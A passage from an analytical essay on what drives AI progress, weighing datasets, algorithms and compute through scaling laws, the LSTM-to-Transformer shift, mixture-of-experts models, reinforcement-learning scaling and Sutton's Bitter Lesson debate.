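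The annual contest used about 1.46 million of ImageNet's pictures, 74 times as many as the leading contest before it, which had used fewer than 20,000. The first two winners used support vector machines, a standard method of the time, and the second hardly improved on the first. Li began to wonder whether ImageNet was too much for the available algorithms. The dataset had been public for two years and had changed very little by itself.

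Later results also count against putting datasets first. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winning top-5 error rates as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (AlexNet's score without extra training pictures), 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. The contest's training pictures stayed the same after 2012, so the sevenfold drop in errors from 2012 to 2017 came from better networks and more compute. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried to separate these two in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* and found that they contributed about equally. The new algorithms mostly reduced the compute, rather than the number of pictures, needed for a given accuracy.

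### Why data and compute need each other

AlexNet had about 50 weights for every training picture, and it memorised the pictures unless the Toronto team took precautions. With the 20,000 pictures of the older contest, it would have had about 3,000 weights per picture. LeCun's 1989 network would have been too small for ImageNet, because 9,760 weights can't store what distinguishes a thousand kinds of object.

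For language models, researchers have turned this into a formula. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, predicts a model's loss, in this case a measure of how badly it predicts the next word fragment:

loss ≈ 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of word fragments in the training text. For a network with 100 million weights, the middle term is 0.77 regardless of how much text it trains on. Increasing the text from 2 billion fragments to 200 billion lowers the last term from 1.02 to 0.28, and after that the network's size limits it more than the amount of text does. A network with 10 billion weights has a middle term of 0.16, but its last term is still 1.02 if it trains on 2 billion fragments.

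Extra size can make up for missing text only to a limited extent. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that even an infinitely large network would need about a tenth as much text as a well-proportioned one to reach the same loss. (With the numbers above, it comes to between an eighth and a ninth.)

In the formula, more text lowers the loss by the same amount for every size of network. In practice, the benefit of more data can depend on the network's size. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, among networks trained on brain scans, larger ones gained more from additional scans than smaller ones did.

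Developers have accordingly increased both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute grows about 5 times a year for the most compute-intensive models, and that training datasets grow 2.5 times a year. Training compute is proportional to weights times text, so network size would double each year if both figures describe the same models. When two inputs grow together, a list of dates can't show which mattered more.

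### How much does better data contribute?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued from experience in the field that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is due to better data. His example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which has almost the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He offered no measurements, but he proposed training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Such an experiment can separate the effects of data and algorithms, at least on a small scale.

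*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Patel's website in 2026, reported such a test. It combined model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. It measured progress by compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old version would need to match the new one. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text gave a gain of 12 and the newest design a gain of 3.7.

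If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to a factor of 44. But the combined gain measured in the experiment was a factor of 1.57 per year, or only about 15 over six years. So the two overlap a good deal, and the split between them is less clean than the headline figures suggest. The results also depend on the choice of test. Training on a large collection that included patents, court opinions and computer code gave worse results than training on an older, much smaller one, probably because the test questions had little to do with patents or code.

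A rougher estimate also gives data a large share of the improvement. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), matching GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000 at the time and $73 seven years later. The post divides this 600-fold drop into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for getting more out of the chips and 8 for better data. These factors are guesses, chosen to multiply to the right total.

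Most of the newer datasets in the experiment are selections from the same source, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that anyone can use. The data improved because developers extracted the text more cleanly and chose pages more cleverly, for instance with a classifier that predicts which pages will make a model better. A classifier is an algorithm, so Wissner-Gross's distinction between datasets and algorithms doesn't really hold up, and a developer can keep a classifier secret like any other algorithm.

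Choosing training data well clearly helps at ordinary scales. *TBDFiltering* (2026) compared models trained on 172 billion fragments of filtered web text with models trained on a random sample, and the models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tasks. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) added controlled amounts of noise to training text and found that a considerably smaller model could reach the same loss when the text was cleaner.

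There is good evidence that this advantage fades as compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million word fragments from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They then trained networks of different sizes on each version for many passes.

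The smallest network, with 15 million weights, looked unlikely ever to do as well when trained on the unfiltered text as on four of the five filtered versions. With enough training, networks with 330 million weights or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five. The larger networks even benefited when Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words shuffled. The researchers tentatively suggest that a large network can handle bad text separately from good text, whereas in a small one the two interfere. A filter also removes some useful text, and a network trained with plenty of compute eventually runs out of things to learn from the rest.

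However, unfiltered text needs an enormous amount of compute to overtake filtered text. For a network with a billion weights, it overtook text from a standard filter after about one pass over the 670 million fragments, but needed about ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. For a full archive of 240 trillion fragments, Mohri and colleagues predict a crossover near 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far and ten times one forecast for 2030.

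Their prediction also extrapolates to an archive 24,000 times larger than any they tested. They used a plain network design with no later training stages, and they mostly measured loss rather than performance on tasks. The exact threshold is therefore doubtful. The direction is more believable because it appeared consistently across their samples and network sizes and explains why the other experiments found such large gains from filtering. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, compute is scarcer than good text, so it makes sense to train only on the best pages. When compute is plentiful and text runs short, a developer can reasonably use nearly everything.

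A secret recipe for filtering web pages should therefore lose value as budgets grow, though it is probably still worth having at present.

### Data that rivals don't share

Whether a dataset leads rivals to similar results depends on who can get it. In 2014 the two best entries in the ImageNet contest came from separate teams at Google and Oxford, with error rates of 6.7% and 7.3%. Both teams had the same pictures and had been able to read about AlexNet. Common Crawl had a similar effect on language models. Any developer with enough compute could train on much the same text, so a shortage of text would not put one developer years behind another.

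Google's 2005 translation system used a public algorithm that was 17 years old, but the text came from Google's own copies of web and news pages, so a university group that had read the same papers could not have repeated the work. Today the companies that run popular chatbots have comparable data in their users' conversations, which outsiders can't download.

Developers now also buy data that was never on the web. Millidge put the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two firms that supply it, at around $1 billion each in 2025, mostly from large AI laboratories. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Doctors, lawyers and other specialists write questions and example answers, and Patel found job advertisements for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. He thinks each skill requires at least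 hundreds of experts.

Purchased data should give a laboratory less of an advantage over its rivals than user data does, since the same suppliers can work for several laboratories. But a rival still has to know which skills it needs data for, be able to pay for that data, and wait for it to be produced. Two laboratories with identical chips can therefore easily end up with models that are good at different things.

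When a program can check answers, such as whether a sum is right or a piece of code passes its tests, a developer can use compute to generate training data. The model tries each task hundreds or thousands of times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that passed. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If its success rate is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but if the rate is one in a million, the chance is 0.1%.

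A model can produce its own training examples once it is good enough, but a slightly weaker one yields almost nothing to learn from. This favours whoever reaches that level first, even if everyone has the same hardware. It also favours developers who have built good tasks. According to Millidge, some of these tasks use near-perfect replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, where a model can practise buying or booking things.

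Patel nevertheless argues that data is why laggards catch up so fast. Rivals can copy much of it by training on a published model's answers (distillation), but they can't copy training tricks this way. His evidence is that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. That fits his argument, but the gap would also be short if the laggards had bought similar data or worked out the tricks themselves.

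## Why do some ideas pay off only at large scale?

Filtering web text helps less as compute grows, whereas some other methods barely beat the older method in a small test, or even lose to it, and then beat it by a wide margin in a large training run. If many important ideas follow this second pattern, they could look useless for years and then appeal to every well-equipped laboratory at about the same time.

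### How an advantage can grow with compute

The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement can depend on how much compute is used, so it is better to treat it as a function than as a single number, which is how people usually give it. Suppose the old method reaches some level of performance with compute *C*, and the new method reaches the same level with *C* / *f*(*C*). Then *f*(*C*) is the compute-equivalent gain at *C*.

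For language models, this function follows from how quickly the loss falls. The Chinchilla formula has a constant term, 1.69, which remains however large the network and the text become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Everything above that constant is the reducible loss. If a developer divides compute sensibly between weights and text, the reducible loss falls as a power of compute. Call it *A*·*C*^(−*a*) for the old method and *B*·*C*^(−*b*) for the new one. The two methods perform equally well when

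A · C^(−a) = B · (C / f(C))^(−b)

and solving for *f*(*C*) gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If *b* is larger than *a*, the gain keeps growing with compute.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.12, so that ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 21% with the old method and by 24% with the new one. The difference is small, but the new method's advantage grows as compute to the power 1 − 0.10/0.12, or 1/6, so a millionfold increase in compute multiplies it by 10. Suppose also that a researcher tests the new method against an old one that uses 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the new method needs twice as much to match it. Most people would drop the new method. But the two break even when the old method uses 64 times as much compute, and when it uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the new method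 needs only a fifth as much, even if nobody has improved it.

(The advantage grows somewhat faster if *C* stands for the new method's compute, because the power is then *b*/*a* − 1. In the example, a millionfold increase in the new method's budget multiplies its advantage by 16.)

### From LSTMs to Transformers

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It is hard to name enough ideas to account for so large a gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find these ideas by experiment.

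The main comparison is between two kinds of network. An LSTM (long short-term memory) reads a text one word fragment at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and nearly all language models now use, can directly access every earlier fragment in the passage.

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that replace one component at a time with an older version. They measured how much more compute a Transformer with 3.6 million weights needed to reach a fixed loss after each replacement.

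| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's computation and not after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| A newer way of encoding word order (rotary encoding) | 1.44 |
| A newer function for each unit's output (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the training steps | under 1.05 |

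These gains do not simply multiply. The separate estimates implied that going from an early Transformer to a modern one would give a gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the Model T did and so make the modern engine look more important than it was. Similarly, a modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this loss, while the separate estimates implied 21.7 times.

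Adding rough figures from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into fragments, and mixture-of-experts designs (explained below) brought the combined factor to about 76. That left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

They then trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text. The reducible loss fell as *C*^(−0.067) for the LSTMs and as *C*^(−0.093) for the modern Transformers. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used for training in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. The early Transformer's exponent was −0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, and the choice of optimiser hardly affected the exponent either. So most of the newer components gave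 a small gain that stayed about the same at every size they tried.

This may explain Ho's large estimate. The training compute of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, so the single switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017 produced larger gains every year afterwards, and a method that compares models by date counts those gains as new progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of identical Transformers trained on growing budgets. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

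### A mistake that grew more expensive

The other change that mattered more at large scale was a correction to a rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule that strongly favoured larger networks. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper recommended increasing network size and the amount of text about equally. Researchers have since traced the discrepancy to the small networks in Kaplan's experiments, to weights that his team left out of the count, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

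Gundlach and colleagues take the Chinchilla formula as correct and calculate what following Kaplan's rule would have cost. Their equations give these figures:

| Training compute | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 270 million weights, 6 billion fragments | 230 million weights, 7 billion fragments | 1.0 |
| 10²² FLOP | 41 billion weights, 40 billion fragments | 5 billion weights, 320 billion fragments | 3.4 |
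| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 trillion weights, 140 billion fragments | 41 billion weights, 4 trillion fragments | 18 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules give nearly the same network, so no experiment of that size could have shown which was right. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the correction came fairly soon after it began to matter, and took a while partly because finding the error required a series of very large training runs. The historical gain is less certain than the figures in the table, because nobody outside the companies knows which models followed Kaplan's rule.

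### How far to trust the total

For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues multiply a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 for the switch to Chinchilla's rule, and 2.6 for everything else, for a total gain of about 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the algorithmic progress of the decade may come to a factor of only 20, compared with the 32 that Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, would have given in ten years.

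The total is very rough. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves to about 100,000 times that much compute. Even the 29-fold gain involves some extrapolation, because the fitted curve implies that to reach that loss, an LSTM would need about eight times as much compute as the largest one used. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

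The total has changed between versions of the work. An earlier abstract by Gundlach and colleagues, in the programme of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, gives 6,930, twice the latest figure. The share has been more stable. An earlier summary by MIT FutureTech, the group behind the research, put it at 91% for the larger budgets of 2025.

A more serious worry is that a deeper or better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with compute than the single-layer one tested. The researchers tried two layers, which did worse at every size, and they tuned the step size separately for each kind of network. But they found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs, while people have spent years learning to scale Transformers, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to the LSTM. It may also be unfair to the Transformer, because the passages were only 128 fragments long, which gave it little earlier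 text to use.

The choice of irreducible loss matters less. Gundlach and colleagues set it at 1.9, and using other estimates, which range from about 1.7 to 2.0, has little effect on the exponents.

They did not test better data, which could easily account for the remaining gap of 6.5 between their total and Ho's, since the experiment on Patel's website found a twelvefold gain from newer text. But the gap may not need explaining. Writing for Epoch AI, Ho says that his estimate relied on the clearly false assumption that every laboratory has equally good algorithms and data at any given time, and that one critic thinks the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho also calls the extrapolation by Gundlach's team heroic, though he gives their explanation a good deal of weight. His later *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) again assumes in its main estimate that gains are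 the same at every scale, and leaves a direct test for the future.

So agreement with the 22,000 figure would not be strong evidence for any theory. There is much stronger evidence that Transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs do. A 2021 study of speech models found the same, and the Transformer exponent of 0.093 is close to what another group measured with similar data. Some other studies found that exponents hardly differ between designs, which fits the flat results for most components here.

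### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which may be too low. In such a model, some layers consist of many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router sends each word fragment to a few of them. The model can therefore have a very large number of weights but use only a small part of them, and thus little compute, for each fragment. Ordinary networks, which use all their weights for every fragment, are called dense.

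In 2022, this idea seemed likely to become *less* useful at scale. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained 168 models with up to 200 billion weights. Experts helped at every size, but they helped less as the underlying network grew. If this trend continued, dense models would eventually do better.

However, they had trained models of every size on the same 130 billion fragments. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) showed that mixture-of-experts models learn slowly at first and need more text before they pull ahead. If the network grows while the amount of text stays the same, both kinds of model end up badly undertrained, but the dense one is affected less. When Krajewski and colleagues chose the best amount of text for each budget and also made the experts smaller,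 the trend reversed. They estimate a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10²⁵.

Those figures are probably too high. The largest models in that study had 3.7 billion weights, counting all the experts, so the second figure is a very long extrapolation. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and usually found gains below 10. They point out that Krajewski's team used the same training settings at every scale, although the best settings change with compute. Tian and Chen's curves also rise with compute, and predict a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP. Their team then trained a mixture-of-experts model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion weights at a time, and compared it with a dense model of 6.1 billion weights trained on the same trillion fragments. The two ended with nearly the same loss, and the mixture-of-experts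 model scored slightly higher on average in tests (45.5 against 44.0), with about a seventh of the compute.

This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with scale still comes mainly from fitted curves on smaller runs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical analysis, describes cases in which adding experts mostly changes the constant and not the exponent, which would keep the gain about the same. Even on Krajewski's optimistic numbers, the gain only doubles when compute rises 100,000-fold, whereas the fitted curves for Transformers and LSTMs imply about a 90-fold increase over such a range.

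Replacing the factor of 2 in Gundlach's total with 7 raises the total to nearly 12,000. But Krajewski's and Tian's designs came after 2023, so they can't explain progress before then.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, a mixture-of-experts design, in 2.8 million GPU hours on chips weakened to comply with export controls. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million GPU hours on better chips. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek's most effective innovations were ones that work best at scale. A company can therefore have far less compute than the leaders and still have enough to benefit from such ideas.

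It is hard to tell in advance whether an idea's gain will grow with scale, as two small improvements from 2026 show. *SMELT* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that runs the middle half of its layers twice, with other dimensions adjusted to keep compute about the same. It saves between 6.8% and 18% of training compute, and the saving grows with the compute budget. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 1.13 to 1.29 from a different design, with no trend over the four scales tested. A developer who tried each idea at only one size would have seen similar gains.

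### Reinforcement learning

The evidence is weaker for the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. There is good reason to expect it to depend on scale, since a small model may rarely solve hard problems and so have few successes to learn from. In a note to his piece for Epoch AI, Ho writes that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. He also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem, which is that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

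Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on comparing training recipes, mostly on maths problems. A model's success rate in these runs follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at a ceiling. If *R* is the success rate after compute *C*, *R*₀ the rate at the start and *A* the ceiling, then

R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

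*C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

Some changes to the recipe only affect how fast a model approaches its ceiling, while others move the ceiling. For example, calculating the last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A recipe that rises quickly towards a low ceiling can therefore lead in a short run but fall behind a slower recipe with a higher ceiling in a long one. In an invented example, two recipes start from zero with *B* = 1. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there in 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 3,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the first leads by 25% to 15%, but the second overtakes it at 9,000 hours. No amount of compute will get the first recipe to 55%, so the second's compute-equivalent gain at that level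 is infinite.

These experiments compare ways of doing reinforcement learning on a given model, so they don't measure whether reinforcement learning as a whole becomes more valuable as models grow. One result suggests that it does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that a larger mixture-of-experts model in Khatri's study overtook a dense model of 8 billion weights while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. But the two models also differed in design and earlier training.

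Khatri and colleagues also found that the early part of a run often predicts the rest. For stable recipes, they could fit the curve to the first half of a run and forecast the second half quite accurately, up to 100,000 GPU-hours. A researcher who looks at how fast each method improves, as well as which one is ahead, can therefore sometimes spot a good idea before it overtakes the others. This still takes a lot of compute, because they exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits as unreliable.

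### Do growing budgets make good ideas hard to miss?

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues from this evidence that if most important ideas gain value with scale, growing compute makes them easier to discover. The essay imagines a world in which nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026. A very bad first version might then have only a hundredfold advantage over an LSTM instead of a thousandfold one, but that would still be impossible to overlook. With larger experiments, researchers would therefore need less judgement to recognise a good idea.

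Forethought applies this to proposals for slowing AI down. If governments let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP while trying to hold back new algorithms, they would probably fail, because the larger runs would reveal ideas that nobody could have noticed before. A cap on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates suggested, since much of the supposed progress in algorithms would slow down along with compute. By the same reasoning, a rival with enough compute could rediscover a company's secrets without much skill or luck.

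The argument is plausible for ideas that someone is already testing. In the example of the five laboratories, larger budgets would help them see the idea's promise, but would do much less to make them try it. (How much compute laboratories spend on such trials is a separate question.)

How quickly the advantage becomes obvious also matters. In the invented example with exponents of 0.10 and 0.12, the advantage doubles each time compute grows 64-fold, which takes about three years if compute grows 4.1-fold a year. With the exponents that Gundlach's team measured for LSTMs and Transformers, it takes a little under two years. During that time, an idea goes from making no difference to halving the compute needed for training, and a laboratory that recognises it early may have it to itself. A rival with a tenth of the compute reaches the same point about 20 months later, assuming both laboratories'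 compute grows at this rate.

Forethought also assumes that a poor implementation loses only part of a large advantage. This was true of Transformers trained by Kaplan's rule, which still beat LSTMs easily. But the disadvantage of using the rule grew with scale, from none at 10¹⁹ FLOP to a factor of 18 at 10²⁴. Other mistakes can stop a method from working at all. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with plain gradient descent if they processed more than 128 passages at a time. Clark's team had plenty of compute and a good idea, but drew the wrong conclusion about the idea's future because they kept the amount of text fixed.

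The essay also uses the past to predict the future, and its evidence from the past consists largely of two changes, one of which corrected an earlier error. Forethought acknowledges that nobody has measured how the gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale, and that ideas that become available at larger scales may be quite unlike earlier ones.

When a secret method's advantage grows with scale, stealing it is less useful to someone with little compute. In the example where the new method is five times as efficient at 10²⁴ FLOP, a thief with only enough compute to match a 10²¹ FLOP run of the old method would gain a factor of about 1.6 in efficiency. The secret would be most useful to rivals with as much compute as its owner, who are also the most likely to discover it themselves.

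## Does the bitter lesson imply that rivals will converge?

If many ideas work only with a lot of compute, researchers should favour methods that can use as much of it as possible. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave this advice in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research. To conclude from his advice that well-equipped laboratories will all end up with the same methods at about the same time, we would need several assumptions that Sutton never makes.

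### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts from the falling cost of computation. He writes that most researchers work as if their computing power will never increase, in which case building human knowledge of the problem into the program would be one of the few ways to get better results. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computing power becomes available.

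Suppose, to invent some numbers, that expert rules improve a chess program as much as 30 times more compute would, and that a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years. After a three-year project, a program that relies on compute alone has 2.8 times as much compute for the same money and still loses badly. After ten years it has 32 times as much and is slightly ahead.

Sutton agrees that building in expert rules and using more computing power need not conflict, but thinks that in practice they do. Researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, and they grow attached to the knowledge they have built in. That knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra compute harder to use.

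He gives four main cases. In chess, the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, but also used self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself. In speech recognition, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and simple shapes, but have since replaced them with deep networks.

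Sutton concludes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, then levels off and even gets in the way. The methods that win in the end are search and learning, because they seem to keep improving however much compute they get. (Like Wissner-Gross's table of datasets, the list contains only successes, so it can't show how many general methods failed.)

### What the essay leaves open

The bitter lesson is a claim about which kind of method wins in the long run. On timing, Sutton says only that the breakthrough comes "eventually". A reader in 1997 could not have used his argument to predict that success in computer Go would take another 20 years.

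Sutton also doesn't say in the essay who will make the breakthrough. In his account, the fields changed once compute was plentiful and somebody had worked out how to use it well. A laboratory might keep that method secret. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton calls AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, in some sense just a scaled-up TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. But he adds that it took a lot of scaling up and a new way of doing the search.

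Sutton also told Patel that he was surprised by how well neural networks handle language, because "language seemed different". So although he wrote "The Bitter Lesson", he did not foresee its most famous apparent example.

To get from the essay to rivals who arrive together, one needs at least three more premises:

1. Compute becomes cheap enough for several groups at about the same time.
2. Few general methods exist, so groups that look for one will find the same one.
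3. The groups are willing to try it.

Falling compute prices help everybody, but groups with less money still have to wait longer to run the same experiment. If compute per dollar doubles every two years and budgets stay fixed, a group with a tenth of the money can afford it about 6.6 years later. A 2026 article on the economics site Econlib points out that people can't see how well a method scales until someone has invested enough to try it at scale. The first premise therefore holds best among a few companies that raise similar sums in the same years.

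The second premise looks the weakest. Search and learning are each a broad class of methods. LSTMs, Transformers and mixture-of-experts models all learn, but the differences between them change the compute needed for a given result by large factors. In a 2026 conversation, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says he never meant that researchers can do without "fancy algorithms", only that the algorithms should scale with computation. A great many different algorithms could meet that condition.

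Sutton's essay is itself evidence against the third premise, about willingness, at least for the past, because the lesson would not have been bitter if researchers had been glad to try general methods. Researchers have since become more willing, partly because so many people have read Sutton. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, reports that researchers at the leading laboratories routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added compute, to guess whether it will work or is even worth pursuing. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton for the investment firm Sequoia, says it may be the phrase she hears most in her meetings.

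Laboratories that filter ideas in the same way will try many of the same ones, which makes simultaneous success more likely than it was in 1990, but they will also reject many of the same ones. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, told Sequoia Capital that the big laboratories are too committed to their products to follow a path on which results get worse before they get better. Javed has a stake in this claim, since he and Sutton founded Oak Lab to follow such a path. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton as calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". If Oak Lab succeeds, it may have those ideas to itself for some time, even though its rivals have far more compute.

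How much the laboratories overlap may also depend on the period. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. Laboratories that are scaling up a known recipe all know what to try next, but they may diverge when they need new ideas and have to guess.

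### How much human design remains?

Within a week of Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a reply, *A Better Lesson*, which argues that human ingenuity has only moved to a different place. People designed convolution, for instance, which builds in the assumption that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more compute. People also choose the rest of the network's structure and how to train it.

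Brooks gives the example of a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting. Researchers could try to fix this with a huge set of well-chosen training pictures, but Brooks calls that "sleight of hand", because they would be putting their knowledge into the labels.

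Sutton had already conceded part of this, writing that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain kinds of invariance (an object remains the same object when it moves). The dispute is therefore partly about how much design is left. One commenter on Brooks's post sensibly suggests building in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones, which convolution does fairly well. Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit reader also favours Brooks, at least at small scale, because a much newer design without convolution's assumptions could not match the old one on the same compute.

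Brooks was less right about hardware. He expected the slowdown of Moore's law to make Sutton's approach impractical, but the compute used for the largest training runs has kept growing fast, mainly because companies spend more. He correctly predicted that the cost would shut out individuals and even large university departments.

If Brooks is right about design, two laboratories can both follow Sutton's advice and still build quite different systems, with different network structures, data and training procedures. Neither can learn the other's choices by buying chips.

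Two chess programs, Leela and Stockfish, succeeded with very different designs. Leela learned chess by playing against itself at an enormous scale, starting with only the rules of the game. Volunteers built it after DeepMind described AlphaZero, which learned the same way. Stockfish searched far more positions but judged each one by rules that people had written. Breunig recounts in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) that the Stockfish team then borrowed Leela's deep learning techniques, trained a network hundreds of times smaller than the largest Leela model, and overtook Leela by combining that network with fast search.

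Breunig considers this a counterexample to the bitter lesson because the smaller network won, but that isn't quite convincing. Sutton recommends both search and learning, and after a few years the Stockfish developers deleted the hand-written rules, which the network had made unnecessary. The story does count against the second premise, though, because both teams used search and learning and arrived at very different mixtures of the two.

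Breunig's other counterexample is a model with only 27 million weights from the company Sapient. It scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles, and beat some much larger language models. But Sapient had trained that version for these puzzles alone, so it shows that a specialised program can work with little computing power, which Sutton doesn't deny.

A more important limit is that search and learning need a goal that a program can measure. Sutton's examples all have one. A chess program wins or loses, and a transcript matches the spoken words or doesn't. Breunig doubts that most companies could define good work clearly enough to train a program on it. A shared measure of success also makes convergence more likely, because any laboratory with enough compute can tell when it has found an improvement. Without one, laboratories have to decide for themselves what counts as better, and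 they may decide differently.

### Do language models fit the lesson?

Sutton has repeatedly said that language models, which learn mostly from what people have written, fit the bitter lesson in one way and not in another. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. He was more cautious in May 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we just have to see" whether an opposing approach will replace them.

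He reasons that the internet let developers use far more compute than before, but the internet's supply of data is limited. Developers usually respond by generating synthetic training data. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "a big mistake", because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed added that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

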